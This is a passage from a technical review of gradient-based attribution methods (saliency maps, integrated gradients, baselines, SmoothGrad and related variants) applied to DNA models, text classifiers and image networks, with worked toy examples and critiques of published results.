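Majdandzic and colleagues conclude that the learned functions largely align with the simplex, because the angles cluster around zero. But the angles of random gradients also cluster around zero, since three of the four dimensions lie along the simplex, and the measured shares of large angles are not clearly lower than those for random gradients. Some of the large angles may come from positions that hardly matter to the network. They note that many large angles occur where the scores are low, and that correcting those makes little visible difference.

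Real data have no known correct saliency map, so for ten ChIP-seq datasets, which record where a particular protein binds to DNA, the researchers used the average map of 50 networks as a substitute. The correction brought individual maps closer to this average at positions with large angles. Averaging suppresses random variation between networks, so this result is good evidence that the correction removes noise that changes with retraining. It provides little evidence about errors that all 50 networks share.

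The motifs also looked cleaner in maps from several larger genomics networks. However, the researchers chose these examples partly because the corrected motifs looked compelling, so we can't tell from them how often the correction helps that much. The researchers say the effect in individual cases is sometimes subtle, and is largest where all four entries have the same sign. They still recommend always applying the correction, because it takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse.

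The correction also leaves some slopes undetermined, because real sequences occupy only the corners of the simplex. Adding c · xA · xC to a model again changes no predictions, since no position holds both letters. But at a position that holds A, it raises the gradient entry for C by c. After the correction, the four entries are still shifted by (−c/4, 3c/4, −c/4, −c/4).

### Integrated gradients on one-hot inputs

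The first added term, c · (xA + xC + xG + xT − 1), has a slope of c in every entry. Integrated gradients multiplies this slope by the distance each entry moves from the baseline. At a position that holds A, the scores shift as follows:

| Baseline at that position | A | C | G | T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | c | 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 0.25 for each letter | 0.75c | −0.25c | −0.25c | −0.25c | 0 |
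| The letter C | c | −c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total stays the same whenever the baseline's entries sum to 1. An all-zero baseline does not meet this condition, since a position with no letter is not DNA. Checking completeness does not reveal the problem, because the added term lowers the output at the all-zero baseline by c for each position it applies to, and the scores still add up to the difference in output.

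Not all studies avoid this shift. *miRBind2 enables sequence-only prediction of miRNA binding and transcript repression* describes a network that predicts where microRNAs, short molecules that silence genes, attach to their targets. The paper uses a method related to integrated gradients with a zero baseline and adds up the attributions for the one-hot entries at each position, so the totals can include c. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* instead uses ten shuffled copies of each input as references. These are valid DNA sequences, so the totals at each position don't shift.

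Keeping only the entry for the letter that is present brings the problem back, even with a uniform baseline. Gradient × input, which *Large-scale data-driven pre-trained DNA models enhance performance across diverse genomics tasks* applies to one-hot DNA, keeps only that entry. In the earlier example, it gives A a score of 0.9, which includes all of c. Correcting such scores requires subtracting the mean gradient across the four letters before multiplying by the input. Subtracting the mean afterward turns (0.9, 0, 0, 0) into 0.675 for A, which still includes three quarters of c.

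### Mutation scans

In silico mutagenesis, or a mutation scan, measures more directly how mutations change a prediction. It replaces each letter in turn with each of the three others, runs the network again, and records the change in output. Every input is a valid one-hot sequence, so neither of the added terms above can affect the result. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* calls such scans the gold standard for scoring mutations, but they need 3L runs for a sequence of length L.

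Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, use the gradient to estimate the effect of each mutation with little computation. Their first-order estimate is a difference between gradient entries, such as GC − GA, which they relate to the mean-gradient correction. Their approximate scans resembled real ones about as closely as the real scans of different models resembled each other. That may be accurate enough for a biologist who would accept any of those models, but a developer debugging one of them needs more precision.

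Scans have remained common as models have grown. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that predicts thousands of laboratory measurements from about a million letters of DNA. Scoring one mutation takes less than a second on a modern GPU, but a full scan would need about three million runs, or up to 35 days, so researchers scan short windows. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* used AlphaGenome to scan the 170 letters around each variant, which meant scoring 510 mutations per variant.

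Avsec and colleagues scanned the DNA around an insertion that activates the cancer gene TAL1 in some leukemias. In the normal sequence, no mutation within 40 letters had a predicted effect on TAL1. With the insertion present, the scan found a new binding motif for the protein MYB, which earlier laboratory work had identified, and a second motif whose role is unknown. To link genes to the often distant stretches of DNA that regulate them, they instead used a score based on input gradients.

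A scan can miss two motifs if either is enough to activate a gene, because mutating one at a time may show no effect. Similarly, removing one suspicious word may not change a spam filter's decision. Scans can also produce sequences that are valid but unlike the training data. The final AlphaGenome model was trained on randomly mutated sequences, and leaving out these mutations made it worse at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers gene expression.

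Other groups use both approaches. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* compares mutation scans with Grad-CAM and finds that they largely agree on the motifs, though the motifs looked better defined in the scans. In *An interpretable bimodal neural network characterizes the sequence and preexisting chromatin predictors*, Srivastava, Aydin and colleagues (2021) used integrated gradients to locate a motif that a network relied on. They then inserted copies of it into random sequences and found that the network's score rose with the number of copies. Combining the two methods makes sense because gradients can be used to search the whole sequence with little computation, and the insertions test the result directly.

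Without such a test, a map can be hard to interpret. Karshenas, Röschinger and Garcia (2026), in *Predictive modeling of gene expression and localization of DNA binding site*, trained 95 networks on regulatory DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*. Their maps recovered 88.4% of the known binding sites and suggested 73 new ones. In the map they discuss in detail, the four letters at each position had nearly equal scores, and they infer that the network relies mainly on position rather than on which letter is there. But a network can respond to a position only through its letter. If the four gradient entries were exactly equal, the gradient would predict no effect from any mutation there. Their formulas are those of Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps might look alike across the four letters anyway. They acknowledge that saliency maps are hard to interpret for discrete inputs.

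### From words to embeddings

The correction would also work for text, with a mean over 50,000 vocabulary entries instead of four. In practice, researchers usually take the gradient with respect to the token's embedding. If g is this gradient at one position and e_w is the embedding of word w, the chain rule gives the one-hot gradient entry for w as

G_w = e_w · g

Replacing word v with word w therefore has a predicted effect of (e_w − e_v) · g.

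To get one score per token, users have to combine the numbers in g. *Heavy-chain immune repertoire sequencing enables language-model prediction of antigen-specific antibodies* takes the length of g, which is never negative and so cannot distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Gradient × input keeps the sign by computing e_w · g, which equals the one-hot score.

This score has a version of the c problem. Suppose a developer adds the same vector u to every embedding and makes the next layer subtract it. The predictions and g stay the same, but every token's score changes by u · g. Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline has the same weakness, because the position of zero among the embeddings is arbitrary. If the baseline is a token's embedding instead, it shifts with the others and the scores stay the same.

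Many language models fill up short inputs with a padding token, "pad", and its embedding is a common baseline. *Improved CRISPR/Cas9 off-target prediction with DNABERT and epigenetic features* uses this baseline with a language model for DNA. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues against this baseline because the padding embedding is untrained and may be all zeros. It could happen to lie close to the embedding of a real word, which would then get a low score just because of that closeness. Enguehard prefers the "mask" token, which models such as BERT learn to treat as a stand-in for any missing word.

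### Discretized integrated gradients

Even with a good baseline, a straight line between two embeddings passes through points that correspond to no word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace it with a path that stays closer to real words. To get from a word's embedding to the baseline in m steps, they repeat the following procedure:

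1. Choose an anchor word from the nearest neighbors of the current word. The "greedy" version picks the neighbor that needs the smallest adjustment in the next step.
2. Keep the anchor's coordinates that lie between the current word and the baseline. Set each of the others to the current word's value, moved 1/m of the way toward the baseline.
3. Add the adjusted point to the path and make the anchor the new current word.

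They then multiply the gradient at each point by the step to the next point and add up the results. Completeness still holds, apart from approximation error.

The tests covered three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa), each trained on three sets of film reviews. One measure was the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-scoring 20% of words were removed. For DistilBERT on SST2, a set of single sentences, the drop was 0.248 with integrated gradients and 0.310 with the greedy version. The average distance from path points to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. Sanyal and Ren report better results than with other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

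It is less clear that staying close to words caused the improvement. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between this distance and a related removal score ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, with an average of 0.32. Each correlation was computed from only three values, one for each type of path. People who ranked the explanations preferred the new method to integrated gradients, but their preference is evidence that its explanations are plausible and doesn't show whether they are faithful to the model.

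Enguehard repeated the comparison with both baselines. For DistilBERT on SST2, removing the top 20% of words lowered the probability by these amounts:

| Method | "Pad" baseline | "Mask" baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (uses no baseline) | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.466 | 0.473 |

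The discretized method beat integrated gradients on this measure in all nine combinations when the baseline was "pad", but lost in all nine when it was "mask". The choice of baseline thus mattered more than whether the path stayed close to real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) develops another path of this kind and reports better results than existing methods on almost all its measures, for both sentiment and question answering.

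### Sequential integrated gradients

Enguehard sees a different problem with the usual path, which is that it moves all the words at once. Halfway along, every word is half replaced by the baseline, and the sentence may have lost its meaning. Sequential integrated gradients keeps the rest of the sentence fixed and moves one word at a time from "mask" to its real embedding. If x is the sentence, x̄ⁱ is the same sentence with word i masked, and j counts the coordinates of the embedding, the score is

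SIG_ij = (x_ij − x̄ⁱ_ij) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_ij (x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ)) dα

The method sums over each word's coordinates to get the word's score, then divides all the scores by a common number. With "mask" as the baseline, it beat integrated gradients on the removal measure in seven of the nine combinations.

Completeness now applies to each word separately:

Σ_j SIG_ij = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

The right-hand side is the change in output when "mask" replaces the word. Apart from the common scaling and numerical error, sequential integrated gradients therefore gives the same scores as masking each word in turn, which doesn't require gradients. For a sentence of 25 words, masking takes 26 forward passes, while the sequential method with ten steps per word takes 250 gradient computations. Enguehard needed about five days to explain 2,000 longer reviews with BERT.

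The equivalence also helps explain the good results, since the removal measure tests something close to what the method calculates. But it means the method misses the same effects that single mutations miss. In the spam filter example, it would give both suspicious words a score of zero, whereas ordinary integrated gradients would split the credit between them.

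## Multiplying by the input and choosing a baseline

Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the noise on empty features. For the toy model f(x) = 2x1 − x2 + 0.5x3 + 0.8x4 at the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the scores become (2, 0, 0, 0). The score for x4 is now 0 instead of 0.8, a weight that training never updated.

Multiplying by the input also removes the −1 on x2, although x2 varied in the training data and its weight reflects something the model learned. If x2 were present, the output would be 1 instead of 2. Suppose the model is a spam filter and x2 marks whether an email uses the recipient's name. The missing name is one reason the spam score is so high, but gradient × input can never show this because it gives every zero input a score of zero.

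Smilkov and colleagues pointed out the same problem in images. If black has the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognizes the ball. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also fails to highlight black pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a killer whale, in which the method failed to highlight the black parts of the animal.

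### The outline of the input

Multiplying by the input can also add structure that the gradient lacks. Smilkov and colleagues warned that an edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. Adebayo and colleagues tested this effect by replacing the gradient with random numbers. They multiplied the same input by two random vectors and found that the input dominated both products, even when the vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods close to gradient × input "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients look noisy.

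Adebayo and colleagues write that this happens especially with sparse inputs, but the experiment used ImageNet photographs, which are not sparse. Their evidence on sparse inputs comes from MNIST, where the digit remained clearly visible in the maps even when they trained the networks on randomized labels. They found the effect particularly prominent where the background is zero.

A short calculation shows how strong the effect should be. Suppose that a share z of the features is zero and the remaining share, q = 1 − z, all have the value 1. Rank the features by the absolute value of their score under each random vector, and let tied features share their average rank. The empty features tie for last place in both rankings, while the active ones come in random order. With many features, the rank correlation between the two maps is close to

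ρ = 3z / (3z + q²)

| Share of features that are zero | Rank correlation of two maps from unrelated gradients |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 81%, as in an average MNIST digit | 0.985 |
| 99%, as in a word-count vector | Above 0.9999 |

If the active features differ in brightness, the correlation is higher still, because both maps share those differences. If the scores keep their signs, the expected correlation is zero. Anyone who compares maps of sparse inputs should therefore keep the signs or compare only the active features. Otherwise, two maps can agree almost perfectly just because they come from the same input.

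Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared integrated gradients with and without the final factor x − x′, which leaves the average gradient along the path when removed. They randomized the weights of an image classifier and compared the new maps with the original one. Maps with the factor scored about twice as high on an index of structural similarity as maps without it. The detailed comparison used one image, and averages over ten images were similar.

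When BERT classified film reviews, multiplying by the input made little difference, and the maps changed when the weights changed, with or without the multiplication. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that each token's score is a sum over its embedding coordinates, in which positive and negative scores cancel. Another likely reason is that a text map shows only the tokens that are present, so it has no blank background against which the multiplication could produce an outline.

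They advise users to compare maps with and without the factor, which for the toy model are (2, 0, 0, 0) and (2, −1, 0.5, 0.8). The comparison shows which scores the multiplication set to zero, but not that the −1 is informative and the 0.8 is noise. Dropping the factor also sacrifices completeness, so the scores no longer divide up the output.

### Shifting the input by a constant

Whether a feature counts as empty depends on how the developer writes the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, turned this into a test. Take a network whose first layer computes Wx + b. Add a constant vector m to every input, and change the bias to b − Wm to compensate. The first layer then computes

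W(x + m) + (b − Wm) = Wx + b

Every neuron has the same activity as before, so the predictions and gradients are the same too. But the gradient × input score of feature i, with slope g_i, is now

(x_i + m_i) · g_i

which differs from the old score by m_i · g_i. Kindermans and colleagues shifted MNIST from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0, and the gradient × input maps changed. Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was a black image in both versions, but failed when it was a vector of zeros in both.

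In the toy model, the same shift means writing absence as −1 and presence as 0. The input becomes (0, −1, −1, −1), and the equivalent model is

f(x) = 2x1 − x2 + 0.5x3 + 0.8x4 + 2.3

The output is still 2, but the gradient × input scores are now (0, 1, −0.5, −0.8). The only feature present scores zero, while the three absent features get nonzero scores. The score for x4, whose weight is untrained, is larger in magnitude than the score for x3, whose weight is trained.

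Kindermans and colleagues treat this as a sign that the method is unreliable. A milder interpretation is that gradient × input has an implicit baseline. In a linear model, it equals integrated gradients from a vector of zeros, and in the new coding that vector represents an input with every feature present. The output for such an input is 2.3, so the new scores add up to 2 − 2.3 = −0.3. The scores are correct for that baseline, but few people would want to compare against it. The developer's mistake was to use the baseline implied by the file format instead of choosing one deliberately.

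Ordinary preprocessing can cause the same mistake. The usual normalization of MNIST turns black into −0.424 and white into about 2.82. Gradient × input then multiplies the slope of every background pixel by −0.424, so the noise on empty pixels returns, at about 15% of the weight given to a white pixel. To measure contributions relative to a black image, the developer has to subtract −0.424 from every pixel before multiplying. Only the subtraction in the normalization causes this problem, because dividing the inputs by a constant multiplies the slopes by the same constant and leaves the products unchanged.

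### Baselines that score absences

With integrated gradients, the user has to choose a baseline explicitly, and commonly chooses a vector of zeros. Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate a problem with this choice using a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's recorded blood sugar were 0, integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give it no importance, although such a level would be fatal.

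They consider several alternatives for images. The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to whichever extreme value is farther from its original value. The uniform baseline gives each pixel a random value from the valid range. The table shows these and other baselines applied to the toy model, where the data mean is (0.25, 0.5, 0.1, 0). A quarter of the training examples contain x1, half contain x2 and a tenth contain x3.

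| Baseline | Score of x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All absent (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All present (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Maximum distance (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Uniform noise, averaged over many draws | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
| Data mean (0.25, 0.5, 0.1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |

x2 gets a positive score whenever the baseline contains some of it, because its absence raises the output. The maximum-distance and uniform baselines therefore give x2 a positive score, but they also bring back the noise on x4 because they assign x4 values it never has in the data. Sturmfels and colleagues also object that the maximum-distance baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it doesn't represent missing information.

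As a compromise, the baseline can be a blurred copy of the image. In a handwritten digit, blurring turns the black pixels near a stroke gray, so the gap at the top of a 4 can get a score, while the corners stay black and score zero. But Sturmfels and colleagues note that a blurred baseline favors fine detail, since a pixel that resembles its neighbors hardly changes when blurred. Blurring also can't be applied to a word-count vector, because its entries have no neighbors.

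Sturmfels and colleagues also try a baseline of random noise centered on the input. This baseline is above the input as often as below it, so in a linear model every score averages to zero over enough draws. They cut the noise off at the limits of the valid range, which prevents this because the noise can then only raise an empty feature and only lower a feature at its maximum. With a small amount of noise, the toy scores are proportional to (2, 1, −0.5, −0.8), the same pattern as for the maximum-distance baseline.

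Only the data mean gives x2 a score and x4 none. In a linear model, if a feature with weight w is present in a share p of the training examples, this baseline gives it a score of

(1 − p) · w if it is present, and −p · w if it is absent

The absence of a common word therefore gets a much larger score than the absence of a rare one. This also reduces the noise on empty features. For a word that occurs in 0.5% of emails, the score for its absence is 200 times smaller than its slope. For a feature that never occurs, the score is exactly zero.

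### Means, medians and real examples

The mean of sparse examples is a dense input that resembles none of them. MNIST digits have 150 non-zero pixels on average, but the mean of all 70,000 images looks like a gray smear and has 719, because it includes every pixel that is non-zero in any image. In scikit-learn's example, the mean document has a small non-zero count for each of the 100,000 words, while no real document contains more than about 1,000 of them. Training does not determine how a network responds to such inputs.

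A mean baseline can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5), where x is 1 in 40% of the training examples and 0 in the rest. The output at the mean of 0.4 is 0, the same as at x = 0, so the absence of x gets an attribution of zero. But the average output over the examples is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the absence of x lowers the output by 0.2 relative to that average.

A median is one way to avoid a dense baseline. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) used the median image of a handwritten 3 as the baseline to explain why a network recognized 300 examples of a 5. It computed attributions along a path through a learned compressed representation. The resulting map marked areas at the top right and bottom left where a 5 should have no ink, and an area at the top left where it should. A median works less well for word counts, because any word that occurs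 in fewer than half of the documents has a median count of zero. The median document is therefore nearly empty, which makes it almost the same as a zero baseline.

Expected gradients uses many real examples instead of one constructed baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))]

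where E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from the training data and over values of α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Each gradient call uses a new baseline and a new α, so the program doesn't have to compute a full integral for each baseline. By completeness, the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the training data. In the ReLU example, the absence of x gets a score of −0.2, as it should.

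The formula can be simplified for features that are always 0 or 1. If feature i is absent from the input but present in a share p of the training examples, its score is

−p × (average slope along the lines from the examples that contain it)

Along each of these lines, the feature moves all the way from 1 to 0, so the score reflects the effect of that full step instead of the slope at zero. Real data can determine the effect of the full step but often not the slope. The lines still pass through blends of two examples, such as a faint 3 on top of a faint 7, so some noise from inputs unlike the real data remains.

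In the journal version, Erion and colleagues show on MNIST that expected gradients can highlight the empty middle of a 0, or the gap at the top of a 4 that distinguishes it from a 9, while integrated gradients from a black baseline cannot. The formula for integrated gradients in that version is missing the factor x − x′, so readers who implement it as printed will get the average slope instead.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested expected gradients on a modified MNIST in which the brightness of a patch in the top left corner reveals the label. The patch is black for the digit 0 and white for the digit 9. The network relied heavily on the patch, and expected gradients highlighted it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would have to give the patch a score of zero on every image of a 0, because the patch in those images is the same color as the baseline.

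The drawback on sparse inputs is sampling noise. Suppose that a word occurs in 0.5% of the training emails and the program draws 200 of them as baselines. The chance that none of the 200 contains the word is

0.995^200 ≈ 0.37

in which case its absence scores zero by accident. Even in a linear model, the standard deviation of the score over repeated runs is about as large as the score itself. With 500 draws, the number that Sturmfels and colleagues used, it is 63% of the score, and reducing it to 10% takes about 20,000. They also observed that expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients for the same number of samples. Scores of common features settle much sooner, so the method is better suited to digits than to large vocabularies.

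The user still has to decide which examples to draw as baselines. By default, Erion and colleagues draw from the whole training set, so the attributions explain why an output differs from the average one. To explain why a network classifies a digit as a 7 and not a 1, they suggest drawing only from the 1s. To explain the predicted risk of death for an 80-year-old, they suggest comparing with other 80-year-olds, so that age doesn't trivially get the largest attribution.

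### Comparing baselines by experiment

Researchers usually compare baselines by removing the highest-scoring features and measuring how much the output changes. Removing a feature means replacing it with another value, which is itself a baseline. The test can therefore favor the attribution baseline that most resembles the replacement.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested their baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by replacing the top-scoring pixels with a mean value or a blurred version. Real training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the test blurred the pixels. When they instead removed a box around the center of each attribution map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. They did not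 settle on a best baseline, but wondered whether uniform noise would do even better if the test replaced pixels with noise.

In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) ran a test of this kind on two classifiers and 1,000 photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with random noise, one after another, and measured the area under the curve of the remaining output, where lower is better.

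| Baseline for integrated gradients | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.63 | 22.87 |
| One random noise image | 21.51 | 21.05 |
| Average over five noise images | 21.54 | 20.99 |

The noise baseline scored better than the black one, as expected, because the test itself replaces parts of the image with noise. Averaging over five noise images made the maps smoother but hardly changed the result. Goh and colleagues argue that both baselines are outliers for networks trained on photographs. They suspect that no single baseline can suit every input and also stay close to the data.

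Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.00007. That p-value overstates the evidence because it treats the measures as independent trials, when they are variations on one kind of test. The differences were also small, such as 3.61 against 3.54 on a measure where plain gradients scored 0.04. Six of the measures replaced features with their mean, which is likely to favor a method whose baselines average out to the mean.

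The study by Jha and colleagues found larger differences, and it includes a feature for which zero plainly doesn't mean absence. Their network predicts splicing, in which cells cut up RNA and join some of the pieces, from 1,357 features such as motif frequencies and the lengths of exons (the pieces that a cell may keep). No exon has length zero. Jha and colleagues sorted the features into 781 groups and counted how many ranked significantly higher for exons with brain-specific splicing than for a random set. All three results in the table use a straight path.

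| Baseline | Significant groups out of 781 |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 |
| Zero vector of an autoencoder, decoded into an input | 73 |
| Median of exons that every tissue keeps | 621 |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses inputs and reconstructs them, so decoding a vector of zeros tends to produce something closer to a real example. The result for the zero baseline is hard to defend, since earlier models had found hundreds of these features relevant. But finding 621 groups hardly narrows the search, since that is 80% of the total and 70 to 100 groups were enough for the best predictions. Jha and colleagues say that finding more features isn't necessarily better. When they checked the results against known regulatory features, the median baseline did better than Deep SHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, and the decoded baseline did about as well as Deep SHAP. Combining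 the zero baseline with a path through neighboring examples found 488 groups, so the baseline was not the only obstacle.

### Sampling baselines along the path

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw baselines from the straight line between a starting baseline and the input, and average the resulting attributions. They prove that this requires no sampling in practice. If the draws are uniform, the average equals

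(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ α · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

which is the formula for integrated gradients with each slope weighted by α. If the slopes contain independent random noise along the path, the variance of each score falls to a third. Tests on three functions of three variables, with artificial noise added to the gradients, gave ratios of 0.334 to 0.339.

The weighting lowers the variance but also weakens the signal. If the true slope is constant, as in one of the three test functions, the weighting halves the score but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 58% of its original value, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by 13%. The signal weakens more when the output saturates. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the score is 0.25 instead of 1, because the weighting suppresses the early part of the path, where the output rises.

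Kamalov and colleagues replace ordinary completeness with a version in which the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output along the path. Each score still includes the factor x_i − x′_i, so empty features still score zero if the starting baseline is zero. The method may suit networks whose output changes mainly near the input, but it doesn't help with empty features.

### When a zero baseline is right

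Absent features often don't deserve scores, though the objections to a zero baseline assume that they do. A user who asks which words in an email caused a filter to flag it wants words from that email. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline exists to represent what is missing, and that nobody wants a method to highlight missing features as important. Smilkov and colleagues defend multiplying by the input on similar grounds. In a linear model, a feature contributes its weight times its value to the total, which is zero for an absent feature.

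On sparse inputs, a zero baseline also keeps every inactive feature at zero along the whole path to the input. The untrained weight of a feature like x4 therefore always multiplies zero and cannot affect which ReLUs are on. A uniform noise baseline activates every such feature, so untrained weights can distort even the scores of active features. Scoring only the ten active features also excludes the 990 noisy scores of inactive features, the largest of which would probably outrank a real score.

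This defense holds only if zero means absence, as it does for word counts or chess pieces but not for blood sugar or normalized pixels. It also requires that the user be asking only about features that are present. A zero baseline can show how much each piece on a chessboard contributes to the evaluation, but not how much it matters that the opponent's queen is gone.

The network's output on the baseline is also worth checking. An email without words or a board without pieces may be as far from the training data as random noise, and a network can give it a high score for some class. If a digit classifier gives a blank image a logit of 5 for "1" and a handwritten 1 a logit of 8, the attributions for the handwritten 1 account for only the increase of 3.

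To study both kinds of feature, a user can compute two attributions, one with a baseline of zeros for the active features and one with real examples as baselines for the absent ones. The two sets of scores need separate rankings because they add up to different totals. For the toy model, the scores from the zero baseline add up to 2, while those from real examples add up to 1.95, the difference between this output and the average output.

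## Averaging and changing the path to reduce noise

Even with a well-chosen baseline, an attribution can be noisy. Most remedies leave the trained network unchanged and average gradients over altered copies of the input or change the path integrated gradients takes from the baseline to the input. Others smooth the function before explaining it, or train a smoother network. The original tests mostly used photographs, where few features are zero, so the methods' behavior on sparse inputs has to be inferred largely from the formulas.

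### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad targets noise across nearby inputs. It makes n copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients:

(1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k)

Each entry of ε_k is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. If the fluctuations are independent between copies, averaging 50 copies shrinks them about sevenfold.

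The researchers judged SmoothGrad's improvement by eye. In a random sample of 200 photographs, its maps looked more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients. The improvement was greatest when the object had a uniform background.

With enough noisy copies, the average gradient approaches the gradient of a smoothed f, which is f averaged over the noisy inputs. Smoothing can therefore remove only slopes that vary within roughly σ of the input. The toy model is linear, so SmoothGrad returns its weights, (2, −1, 0.5, 0.8), and x4 keeps its score of 0.8 even though its weight was never trained. Averaging over retrained networks would shrink that score.

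On a sparse input, the noise also makes the empty features nonzero. For an MNIST digit with σ = 0.15, the noise vector has a length of about 4.2, compared with about 9.4 for a typical digit. The problem is worse with large vocabularies. If an email contains 500 of 100,000 possible words, each coded as 1, its vector has a length of 22 and the noise has a length of 47. About half of the empty entries become negative, although a word can't occur a negative number of times. SmoothGrad then averages gradients from a region that contains no real emails, where untrained weights help determine which ReLUs are on.

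Smilkov and colleagues also show SmoothGrad maps of MNIST digits, again without a numerical measure of quality. The noisy copies look least like real images where the background is blank, so a cleaner map there is weak evidence of a better explanation.

### Dropping the saturated part of the path

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that much of the attribution comes from parts of the path where the output barely changes, although the method was meant to collect gradients where it does change. They used integrated gradients to explain the Inception-v3 classifier's outputs on 2,500 photographs. On average, the logit completed 90% of its change in the first 28% of the path. The rest of the path accounted for only 10% of the change, but its attribution vector was about 2.5 times as long as that of the first part. Large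 positive and negative scores cancel in the total, so checking completeness doesn't reveal them.

Their remedy, Split IG, finds the first point α* at which the output has covered 90% of its change and stops there:

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀^α* ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores add up to 90% of the change in output. To test them, the researchers removed pixels from highest-ranked to lowest, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two output curves. The area was 0.284 for Inception-v3, up from 0.249 with ordinary integrated gradients, and 0.142 for VGG-19, up from 0.128. The maps also changed less when the researchers added small random perturbations to the images.

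With a zero baseline, empty features still score zero, so Split IG can only improve the scores of active features in a sparse input. It keeps the part of the path nearest the baseline, where an email contains only a small fraction of each word. Path-sampled integrated gradients gives more weight to the end of the path, so it emphasizes the gradients that Split IG discards.

### Moving the least sensitive features first

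Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, attribute part of the noise to irrelevant pixels that have large gradients along the straight line. These gradients tend to point in similar directions at different steps, so they add up instead of canceling. Guided integrated gradients tries to avoid them by choosing its path as it goes:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point.
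2. Among the features that have not yet reached their final values, select those with the smallest absolute slopes. In practice, the program selects 10% of them.
3. Move only the selected features toward their final values.
4. Add each feature's slope times the distance it moved to its score, and repeat until every feature has arrived.

If S is the set of selected features, the update rule is

dγ_i/dα = x_i − x′_i if i is in S, and 0 otherwise

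The path can stray far from the straight line, so one variant forces it through evenly spaced points on that line, called anchors. Completeness holds with or without anchors. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for one input can't run in parallel.

The table shows how well the maps matched regions people had marked. A score of 1 means that every pixel inside the regions ranks above every pixel outside, and 0.5 is chance. The retina results are for a model that detects diabetic eye disease.

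| Method | ImageNet photographs (Inception) | 165 retina images |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, ignoring the model | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.637 |

SmoothGrad helped the most on photographs but reduced the retina score to about that of an edge detector. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser attributions may suit the retina images. These images are not sparse inputs, but SmoothGrad may also do poorly on other tasks where the evidence is a few small spots.

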